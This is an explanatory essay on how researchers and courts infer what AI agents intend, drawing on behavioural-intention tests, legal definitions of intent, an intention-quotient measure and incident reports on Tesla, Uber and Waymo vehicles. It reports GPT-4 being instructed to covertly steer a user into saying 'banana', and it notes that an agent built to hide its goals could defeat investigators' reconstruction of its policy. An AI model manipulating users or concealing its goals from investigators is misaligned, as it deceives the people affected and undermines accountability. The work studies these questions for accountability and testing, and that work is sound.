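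slow, with 8 seconds guaranteed: −8 − 200 × 0.001 = −8.2

This is better than −10, so the car would slow down, and early arrival is what it intends. Now suppose instead that slowing down took the usual 12 seconds and carried the same risk as going fast:

slow, with the higher risk guaranteed: −12 − 200 × 0.01 = −14

That is worse than −10, so the car would still go fast. The higher risk is a foreseen side effect, since the car was not going fast in order to raise the risk.

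The careful car misled by a parked van (w = 2000, with both risks underestimated tenfold) produces the same four numbers. It also intends to arrive early and treats the risk as a side effect. The two cars have the same intention, even though the careful car gives collisions ten times as much weight.

Suppose instead that a car values collisions (w = −2000) and can swerve towards the pedestrian. Swerving takes 10 seconds and hits the pedestrian with probability 0.9, so it is worth −10 + 1800 = 1790 to this car, while driving straight past at full speed is worth only 12. If driving straight on were guaranteed the same chance of a collision, it would be worth 1792 and the car would no longer need to swerve, so the car intends the collision.

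| Car | Action | What it intends | Foreseen side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty (w = 200) | Passes fast | Early arrival | Higher risk |
| Careful (w = 2000), misled by the van | Passes fast | Early arrival | Higher risk, which it underestimates |
| Careful, with a clear view | Slows down | Lower risk | Delay |
| Careful, with a clear view and 20 seconds to save | Passes fast | Early arrival | Higher risk |
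| Values collisions (w = −2000) | Steers at the pedestrian | Collision | Slight delay |

The third and fourth rows show the same car, with the same values and accurate information in both. It acts for the sake of safety when going fast would save 4 seconds, and for the sake of time when going fast would save 20 seconds. So two cars can have the same intention but different values, and one car's intention can change from day to day while its values stay the same.

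A harmless intention therefore does not establish that a car shares human values. Wanting to arrive early is harmless, and nearly every driver wants it. The hasty car differs in how much risk it will impose on other people to arrive early, and a tester can't learn that from its intention. If a tester finds that a car intends a collision, however, the car fails at once under almost any standard. Finding out the intention can rule out malice, but the tester must still estimate the trade-off weight and check what the car believed about the risk.

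### When the law counts a side effect as intended

If Bob destroys Alice's car, he might object to paying for it because he never meant to destroy it. Courts have long dealt with such excuses. Hal Ashton of University College London based his *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* on English and American criminal law, partly because he thinks a definition based on precedent protects programmers better. The law distinguishes *direct intent*, where the person aims at the result, from *indirect* or *oblique intent*, where the person aims at something else but knows that the result is practically certain to come with it.

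Direct intent covers the means an agent chooses as well as the end. In 1960 an English court held that a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Direct intent also covers results the agent is unlikely to achieve, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. A typical case of indirect intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance on it. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. English law can treat this as murder.

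Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the passengers' deaths are an unintended side effect. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds a rule that an agent obliquely intends a side effect whose probability exceeds some threshold, either overall or assuming the agent gets what it wanted. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they will be dead if the bomber collects his insurance.

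By this rule, the hasty car doesn't obliquely intend a collision, because the chance of one is only 1% even when the car arrives early. Knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of that size is closer to recklessness. But if the tester describes the outcome as exposing the pedestrian to ten times the risk, the car does obliquely intend it, because a fast passage is certain to cause that exposure. Ashton points out that automation can also turn a tiny risk into a probable harm through repetition. Over 1,000 independent fast passages at 1% each, the chance of at least one collision is above 99.99%. A company that knew this and sold the car anyway would be like the bomber, at least in foreseeing the harm.

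Indirect intent can be easier to establish than direct intent because its definition does not refer to the agent's utility function. An investigator needs to know only the agent's broad aim and how likely the agent thought the side effect was, which some cars would have logged. The weakness of this test is that it relies on the agent's own estimate. Ashton considers it conceivable that an algorithm could escape a finding of intent by misjudging probabilities. For example, a car whose software always underestimated risk would never count as knowing that it was endangering anyone.

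Ashton's definition of direct intent is much stricter towards the car. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result and foresaw that its action could cause it. The agent must also have aimed at the result, but Ashton counts this condition as met if the agent had another available action that it thought less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this means that a car passing fast always directly intends a collision, because slowing down would have been safer. Even a car passing slowly would intend one if it could have stopped. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting what courts do when they can't know what a defendant was thinking, as when somebody fires a loaded gun at another person's head. He admits that the clause needs care, since a car that minimised every risk might never leave the garage.

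I think Ward and colleagues' definition is more useful to a tester here because it distinguishes a car that accepts a risk from one that seeks a collision, and the two need different repairs.

### Inferring the intention from behaviour

These calculations require the agent's beliefs and utilities, which an observer at the kerb doesn't have. Ward and colleagues therefore also define *behavioural intention*, which requires neither. The observer fixes an outcome in the real environment, so that the agent's actions no longer affect it, and watches whether the agent changes what it does. If the car slows down once slowing no longer delays its arrival, it was going fast to arrive early.

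This test provably gives the same answers as the original definition under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, which means it chooses the best available policy after every possible intervention. It must also depart from the alternative policy only when doing so earns it strictly more. The second assumption deals with ties, such as when a car with w = 0 is guaranteed an 8-second passage either way and has no reason to prefer fast or slow. If it kept going fast out of indifference, the observer would wrongly conclude that it had never cared about arriving early.

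The first assumption is harder to satisfy. The hasty car, with β = 0.2, is only noisily rational and goes fast 61% of the time. Guaranteeing it an 8-second passage when it slows lowers this to 41%, so a tester would need roughly a hundred passages under each condition to detect the change reliably. Making the slow passage as risky as the fast one instead raises the figure from 61% to 69%. If the tester counts any change as evidence of intention, the car will wrongly appear to intend the risk. The tester therefore has to check the direction of the change, because only the guarantee of early arrival makes the car choose the slow passage more often.

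The observer also needs to see the situation as the agent does. In the nervous driver example, an observer who knew who the pedestrian was and assumed the driver knew too would mistake the accident for a murder.

Ward and colleagues used behavioural intention to judge the CoinRun agents. The first agent ran to the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with the coin in various places changed its route to get it, so it did intend to. Strictly, the researchers should have checked every set of outcomes that includes the coin, but with 20 possible outcomes there are more than half a million such sets. They accept that checking them all is infeasible and claim only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour.

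Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, intervening by changing the prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin unless they were allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help, since it changed its advice once help was certain.

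In another trial, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a good choice, but if the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By the test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on as soon as the user did. The test therefore also counts "monkey" as intended, as a means to "banana".

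The test failed in a third trial. GPT-4 translated a text containing dangerous instructions when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described. The intervention fixed one outcome in advance, that the user had the dangerous knowledge, and GPT-4's behaviour changed. Applied mechanically, the test therefore implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to spread that knowledge.

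Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions' purpose until the user named it, in which case it resembles the driver who didn't recognise his uncle, and the verdict is wrong. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They think the verdict might then be correct. I doubt that, because a translator who knows what a text contains may still be translating only to be helpful, with the reader's new knowledge as a foreseen side effect. On either explanation, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also gave GPT-4 information or shifted its priorities.

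The same confusion could affect the successful trials. Mentioning the ambulance guaranteed help, but it may also have made the question about aspirin look like a request for first aid while waiting. The published demonstrations are single exchanges, and Ward and colleagues note that a model's replies can depend on small details of a prompt. A tester could add a control sentence that mentions the danger without guaranteeing the outcome. If GPT-4 also refuses after that sentence, its refusals are not evidence of what it had intended.

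The theorem applies to GPT-4 only if the model is at least approximately robustly optimal. Ward and colleagues argue that it is, because it adapts to changes in its prompt across tasks as different as programming and translation. They also cite a proof that agents which adapt nearly optimally must have learned an approximately correct causal model of their environment. But they concede that it is unclear how far language models meet the assumption. The models in Mishra and colleagues' experiment that answer "A" wherever the correct option is placed don't meet it on those questions.

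### Whether a language model can intend anything

Some researchers object to using the word "intention" for such systems. Shanahan (2022) warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* that philosophically loaded words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. He recommends that people repeatedly remind themselves how the systems work. When a model writes "I need to make the user say 'monkey' first", it has produced a plausible sentence, but that sentence need not describe anything that caused its next message.

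Ward and colleagues reply that a definition avoids this problem if researchers can test it by observing behaviour. When they write that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana", they mean that it stopped hinting when the user had said the word and kept hinting when the user had not. Someone who thinks GPT-4 has no mind can check this claim and agree with it.

This reply implies that many simple systems also have intentions. A thermostat stops heating when something else warms the room, so it behaviourally intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it gives a court no reason to treat GPT-4's intention like a person's.

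*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) extends the definition further. It calls the definition behavioural rather than mentalistic and applies it to an algorithm's design, so that an outcome counts as intentional if the architecture was chosen to cause it. But that purpose is the designers', and the algorithm may end up pursuing a different one.

Shanahan and other colleagues have suggested describing a language model's dialogue as role play. His follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), mentions this as a way to use human terms with less risk of being misled, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for separating a model's fluent language from claims about an inner self. On this view, GPT-4 was playing a character who wanted to hear the word "banana". The behavioural test gives the same result whether or not the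 tester describes the dialogue as role play, but the tester should not expect the intention to persist after someone removes the instruction that created the character.

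## Measuring evidence of intention in a simulated collision

After a collision, an investigator can't rerun the drive a hundred times with early arrival guaranteed. They have one trajectory and may be able to get the car's software from its maker. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose using both to calculate how likely the car's policy made the collision, compared with the other policies it could have followed in the same situations.

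They aim to help decide who is accountable. They assume that the maker of a car that hits people on purpose should face a stricter standard than the maker of one that hits them through negligence or by accident. In some older AI programs, the programmers wrote the agent's intentions into the code, so an investigator could read them there. A car that learned to drive by trial and error has no intentions written in its code.

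### The intention quotient and the scope of agency

The investigator first chooses an event, here a collision, and models the car's surroundings as a Markov decision process. For each situation on the trajectory, the investigator then finds three probabilities of a collision: the highest, under a policy designed to cause it; the lowest, under a policy designed to avoid it; and the probability under the car's own policy. All three are calculated with *probabilistic model checking*, a set of algorithms that compute such probabilities exactly from the model.

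The *scope of agency* is the difference the car could have made:

scope = highest − lowest

The *intention quotient* is the position of the car's own probability between the two extremes:

quotient = (car's own − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A quotient of 1 means that no other policy would have made the collision more likely, and a quotient of 0 means that none would have made it less likely. If the car had perfect knowledge and flawless training, only a quotient of exactly 1 would count as evidence that it intended the collision. Cano Córdoba and colleagues relax this requirement because a car trying to hit someone may have an inaccurate picture of the road. Filip Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, adds that the car's training may have stopped too early, or the car may also be pursuing other goals.

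In an invented example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb when the car is twenty metres away, and the car hardly slows. At five metres it brakes as hard as it can, but by then even full braking leaves a 0.7 probability of a collision.

| Situation | Lowest | Car's own | Highest | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty metres away | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Five metres away | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
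| Both together | | | | 0.67 | 0.3 |

The scope for the whole trajectory is the plain average, 0.3. The quotient is an average weighted by scope:

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.67

Without the weights, the score would be 0.4. The weights stop a car from improving its score much by braking once braking hardly matters.

To reach a verdict, the investigator sets one threshold for the scope and two for the quotient. With the values that Cano Córdoba and colleagues use, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less counts as evidence that the car did not intend the event, provided the scope is at least 0.5. In all other cases, including the invented example, there is no verdict.

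The thesis calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. It suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, since a criminal court demands stronger evidence than a civil one. The quotient describes the car's behaviour, so a value of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% probability that the car intended the collision. A car that acts at random can also score high by chance.

### A parked truck and a slippery road

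The case study simulates a 60-metre stretch of road with a crosswalk. At each step, the car brakes, accelerates or coasts, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves partly at random but tends to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and part of the road is so slippery that braking may have no effect. The model has about 120,000 states. In the trajectory under investigation, the car hits the pedestrian.

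"Hits" has a loose meaning here. The published formula counts a collision when the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road or across it. The "or" is presumably a misprint for "and", because otherwise a car forty metres away could count as hitting someone crossing ahead of it. Even with "and", passing someone four metres away would count as a collision.

The researchers compared the car only with policies that keep moving whenever no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Without this restriction, the lowest probability could come from a car that never leaves the start of the road, and ordinary driving would look dangerous by comparison.

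The original trajectory had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of only 0.18. The car had behaved almost as dangerously as it could, but even the safest policy would not have made a collision much less likely on that road. The researchers therefore generated *counterfactual scenarios*, variants of the drive with some facts altered. They varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of the car, and whether the truck was there. They drew these values at random from fixed ranges and added five variants at a time.

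| Trajectories, including the original | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 trajectories, the car met both thresholds, which counted as evidence of intention. The calculation took about five minutes on an ordinary processor. The quotient had passed 0.75 after the first five variants, and the other fifteen were needed only to raise the scope. The car had the most influence when the road was dry, the view was clear and the pedestrian was bold.

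The car had little influence over the original collision, and adding dry-road variants to the average doesn't change that. The 21 trajectories show that its policy favours collisions in situations like this one, which helps predict what it will do next. But they are weaker evidence about whether it brought about this particular collision.

Stopping as soon as the averages meet the thresholds could also produce a wrong verdict for a car whose quotient is close to 0.75, because one unusual batch might be enough to meet them. This probably wasn't a problem here, since the quotient varied by only a few hundredths when the researchers repeated the procedure. In a dispute with more at stake, both sides could agree on the number of variants in advance.

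### Three drivers on the same road

Cano Córdoba and colleagues ran the same analysis on two more cars. The thesis describes the design of all three. The first car, discussed above, drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets an opportunity. The second is reckless and ignores where the pedestrian is, and the third drives cautiously.

| Car | Trajectories used | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
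|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intention |

The three cars were hard to tell apart on the original trajectory, but one variant in which the car had more influence clearly distinguished them.

The reckless car's case was still undecided after 100 trajectories because its quotient had settled at about 0.53, halfway between the two thresholds. More variants would only have confirmed that figure. Too little influence over the outcome doesn't explain the result, since the reckless car had more than either of the others. According to the thesis, a car trying to hit the pedestrian waits until they are vulnerable, while a reckless car drives the same way wherever they are. The reckless car therefore makes a collision more likely than a careful car would, but less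 likely than a car trying to cause one.

The thesis interprets intermediate quotients as a sign of recklessness or negligence. On that interpretation, the 100 trajectories produced a result, and calling it "not enough evidence" is misleading.

The thesis also proves that the quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it. The cautious car therefore scores 0.86 for avoiding a collision, the same score the opportunistic car gets for causing one. To get a verdict of no intention, a car has to behave much as if it were trying to avoid the collision, so a car that is indifferent to colliding usually won't get that verdict.

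These results are more a demonstration than a test, because the researchers constructed the fatal trajectory and designed the cars themselves, and the measure recovered the differences they had put in. The thesis says that a thorough validation would compare the quotients with people's judgements of what various cars intended.

### Whether a car that only wants speed could score high

A car whose only goal is to arrive early may drive in a way that makes collisions likely. The quotient measures how likely the policy makes the collision, but not whether the car drives that way in order to collide. Neither the paper nor the thesis works through this problem in detail, but the invented crosswalk example shows how it could arise.

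A car that gives collisions no weight (w = 0) and always picks its best option will always pass fast. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it can't intend a collision. With a careful pedestrian, the collision risk is 0.001 if the car passes slowly and 0.01 if it passes fast, as before. With a careless pedestrian, the assumed risks are 0.1 and 0.65. Steering at either pedestrian causes a collision with probability 0.9.

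| Pedestrian | Policies compared | Scope | Quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Slow, fast | 0.009 | 1 | None |
| Careful | Slow, fast, steering at the pedestrian | 0.899 | 0.01 | Evidence of no intention |
| Careless | Slow, fast | 0.55 | 1 | Evidence of intention |
| Careless | Slow, fast, steering at the pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.69 | None |

The car has the same values and drives the same way in all four rows. In the second row, it appears to be avoiding a collision because steering at the pedestrian is so much more dangerous than driving fast. That result is too favorable, since the car is completely indifferent to collisions. In the third row, it appears to intend a collision only because no policy in the comparison is more dangerous than driving fast.

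Leaving out very safe policies also works in the maker's favor, because it raises the lowest probability and so lowers the quotient of any car that isn't already at the maximum. The maker would like the comparison to include drivers who try to kill pedestrians and exclude very careful ones, while the injured pedestrian's lawyer would like the reverse. The thesis recommends that everyone involved agree on the thresholds beforehand. They should also agree on the comparison policies, which can change the verdict just as easily.

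The cars in the case study could brake, accelerate or coast, but not steer. The most dangerous policy could therefore use only speed and timing, which should make a merely fast car look more like a malicious one than it would on a real road. The reckless car still scored only 0.53. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one type of reckless driver on one simulated road.

The two motives are easier to separate in a situation where speed makes a collision less likely. Suppose the pedestrian will reach the car's lane in ten seconds. A car that passes in eight seconds is gone by then, and its risk is 0.001. A car that wants to hit the pedestrian can slow down to arrive at the same time, which raises the risk to 0.6. The car that wants only speed has a quotient of 0 here. The scope-weighted average of this result and the third row of the table is 0.48, close to the reckless car's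 0.53.

The investigator can also calculate the quotient for a different event, such as passing within eight seconds. For the fast car, this quotient is 1 in both situations, while its quotient for a collision falls from 1 to 0. Passing early is therefore the better candidate for what the car intends. The variants in the case study are not ideal for this comparison because, as the thesis defines them, they keep the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian and still end in a collision. The investigator therefore observes the car only in situations that lead to one.

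### When the car is mistaken

All three probabilities depend on an accurate model of the road, the car and the pedestrian. The model treats the pedestrian's decisions as chance events, so the probabilities will be wrong if real pedestrians are more careful than it assumes. The investigator also needs the car's policy for every relevant situation. If the car runs on a neural network, someone first has to work out which action it would choose in each modelled state. Inverse reinforcement learning could help reconstruct an unknown policy from recorded drives, but according to the thesis, the reconstruction must be accurate enough to support an accusation, and an agent built to hide its goals could make it inaccurate.

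Even with a perfect model, the quotient doesn't account for what the car believed. Suppose the careful car (w = 2000), which underestimates the risks tenfold when a van hides the kerb, always picks the option it considers better. It passes fast when the van is there and slowly when it isn't. If the investigator compares only these two ways of passing, the car's quotient is 1 with the van and 0 without it, which averages 0.5 over equal numbers of both situations.

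The reckless car in the case study scored almost the same as the careful car, although it ignored pedestrians altogether and the careful car protected everyone it could see. A middling quotient can therefore mean either indifference or a mistaken belief. An investigator can often tell which by looking at the scenarios with and without the obstruction separately before averaging them.

The thesis gives its own example of a car whose faulty perception confuses 30 with 80 on speed-limit signs, so it accelerates to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30. By the quotient, this is evidence of intentional speeding. The thesis accepts this result because the fault is systematic and, for other road users, equivalent to deliberate speeding. That may be fair when a court is deciding how seriously to treat the maker. But it would mislead an engineer, who might retrain the car to respect speed limits when it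 already does, and leave the faulty perception in place.

The thesis also proposes a measure of *commitment*, based on how the quotient changes over time. A car is committed to an event if, from some moment on, its quotient stays above a threshold for as long as the event is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This could distinguish a car that steadily works towards a collision from one whose average quotient is high only because of a few moments. The case study doesn't apply this measure to its three cars, so it doesn't show how well the measure works.

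### Putting the questions to the program

An overlapping group of researchers developed a method that needs no model of the surroundings. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) compare it to cross-examining a witness. Their tool, soid, uses the car's actual program and the log of what the car perceived. The investigator can ask whether the car did something, whether it might have done something else under different circumstances, and whether it would always have done the same.

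To answer, soid uses *symbolic execution*, which runs the program with symbols in place of some inputs and records the conditions that lead to each path through the code. A solver then checks whether any input in the permitted range would produce the behaviour, and gives an example if one exists. The answer therefore covers every input in that range, whereas the 21 trajectories in the truck case were only a sample.

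Judson and colleagues tried this on a simulated crash at an intersection. A self-driving car without the right of way perceived that another car was signalling a right turn, and drove into the intersection. The other car went straight and they collided. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car. The standard version received a heavy penalty for crashing and a reward for speed. The impatient version was rewarded only for speed. The pathological version received a large reward for crashing and a small one for speed.

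| Version | Did it move? | Might it have stayed if the other car's signal had been different? | Might it have stayed if the other car's signal and position had both been different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | Yes | No | No |
| Pathological | Yes | No | Yes |

All three versions did the same thing in the actual crash, but the questions asked with soid had a different set of answers for each. The answers distinguished the impatient version, which wants only speed, from the pathological version, which seeks crashes. The impatient version moved in every situation the questions covered, while the pathological version sometimes waited. Judson and colleagues suggest that a car seeking crashes might wait to lure the other car into its path.

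However, a harmless car could produce the same answers as the pathological one. Suppose a car can't read turn signals but gives way whenever another car is close. At the recorded distance it would move whatever the signal, and at a shorter distance it would wait. The investigator would have to look at the example the solver supplies and ask further questions, such as whether the car waits until the other has passed or pulls out in front of it. Soid can establish that the car would have waited, but it has no model of the surroundings, so it can't establish whether waiting would have made a crash more likely. The calculation by Cano Córdoba and colleagues is designed to supply that information.

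Examining the whole program can also help uncover mistakes like the misread speed limit. In a second test, the researchers used a program that classifies people's health risk partly by body mass index. The program expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so it calculated an index that was far too low and classified a high-risk person as low risk. The rule for judging risk was sound, so an investigator who examined only that rule would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers asked whether any weight would have led to a high-risk result, soid took about four seconds to find one.

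An implausible answer to such a question can point to the fault. For someone 70 inches tall, the program would calculate an index of 30 only if they weighed 147,000 pounds.

Each question about turn signals took about 8 seconds to answer. Letting the other car's position vary as well raised this to two to five minutes, because the program then had 19 possible paths instead of 3. The tool assumed that the program always responds the same way to the same inputs and that the log was accurate. It did not yet support deep neural networks. Judson and colleagues call this an important gap because many modern learned agents rely on such networks.

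## Automated cars on public roads

When an automated car breaks a traffic law or hurts somebody, its manufacturer usually holds the program and the logs. In the United States, outsiders learn what they contain mainly through two agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes recall reports. Manufacturers write these reports, so they contain inside knowledge but give the manufacturer's version of events. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and doesn't assign blame.

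### A setting that rolled through stop signs

Starting in October 2020, some cars running a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). A bystander might have concluded that such a car valued saving a few seconds over the safety of people at the intersection, or that it had failed to detect the sign.

The cars were following a setting. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla explained that it had designed the "rolling stop" function, which worked only if it was switched on in the car's settings. Every road into the intersection also had to have a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be moving slower than 5.6 mph, have a sufficiently clear view, and have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

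This is the kind of threshold rule that Sarkar and colleagues called satisficing. The car saved time by skipping the legally required stop, but only after it had assessed the intersection as safe enough. Skipping the stop removed some protection for anyone its cameras had missed. An observer could have discovered part of this without seeing any code, by checking whether the same car stopped when someone was waiting to cross. But only Tesla's list of conditions showed that people had chosen the behaviour in advance.

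According to Insurance Journal (2022), Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". But after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. A year later, it recalled 362,758 cars with the same driving software. According to Fortune (2023), the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included cars that did not come to a complete stop, so disabling the function evidently hadn't solved the whole problem.

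### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car approached at 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph. The road was dry and lit, and the NTSB found that the car's mechanical condition did not contribute to the crash. Judged by its trajectory alone, the car looks indifferent to her.

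NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reported that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph, a car travels about 110 metres in that time, and hard braking on a dry road would stop it in roughly 30. But the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not recognise that a bicycle was moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

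It was then too late to stop but not too late to slow down. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked hard at that moment, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph, but Uber's design ruled this out. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have required more braking than the system allowed, and Uber relied on the human operator to reduce the impact. The operator had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

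Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Streetsblog USA (2019) reported that it did so to prevent stop-and-go driving. If that is right, the engineers traded safety for a smoother ride before the car set off, whereas the software misjudged what it had detected and where the pedestrian was going. A tester who asks only whether a car "saw" the pedestrian would miss this distinction.

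The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and traced several contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety culture. After the crash, Uber enabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB considered this an improvement because it added a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's software interpreting the situation correctly.

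### Driving on past a school bus

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on too early. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a student was still crossing the street.

These cars had apparently detected the buses, since they slowed down for them, and their brakes worked. An observer who had ruled out detection and brake failures might have concluded that the cars gave too little weight to children's safety relative to avoiding delay.

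Waymo's engineers found another cause, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software is designed to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. An update released in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the car intended to stop obstructing that vehicle, because it would presumably have stayed where it was if the vehicle had been guaranteed to get through anyway.

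A false belief and a priority both contributed to this failure. The software could already rank clearing the road above waiting for the bus before August. That priority did no harm then because the cars didn't wrongly conclude that they were blocking anyone at these stops. Thousands of correct stops before the update would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritise clearing the road over waiting for a bus with its signals on. This should help even if the cars still sometimes wrongly predict that they are in the way, because they now have to wait anyway. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

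The violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported a complaint from Austin's school district that five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of the cars may not yet have had the update, but that can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026, which the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes in a preliminary account. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

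To a bystander, this would have looked like the earlier violations, because the car stopped, waited briefly and drove on. But the new priority may have been working as Waymo intended. The car had a false belief about the signals because a human assistant had given it a wrong answer, and retraining the car to give more weight to children's safety would not have corrected that answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes one of the inquiry's aims, which is to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". Waymo says its cars have received no citations for running school bus stop signs since March 2026.

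### Cases without a settled cause

Even a company with access to its cars' software can't always tell whether a mistake came from a wrong belief or a wrong priority. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on one day in May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed the Phoenix incidents to a failure to recognise the signs. It said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the Bay Area cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

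The fix improved recognition, changed the priority and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Making all three changes together was sensible engineering, but if the cars now avoid construction zones, their behaviour won't show which change was responsible. Waymo could find the cause by replaying the May drives in simulation with one change at a time.

In another recall that spring, the cars did detect the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. That description fits both a car that underestimates the danger and one that accepts too much of it.

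In October 2025, NHTSA began a much larger investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports that the cars had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. A dispatch by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reproduced in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), counted 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the software misread traffic lights or failed to stop completely at red ones. Running a red light doesn't show whether the software misread the light or ignored it, and the two faults need different repairs.

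These Teslas also have a driver who can intervene, so the software may not have set the speed. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported the NTSB's finding that a driver in Texas had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, so that car's speed is not evidence of the software's priorities.

Investigators have made more progress in a separate inquiry into how the same software performs in glare, fog and dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or warned the driver only just before the impact. It had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A later Tesla update would have made a difference in only three of nine incidents. This evidence points to a failure of perception,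 but it does not establish that the failures at red lights had the same cause.

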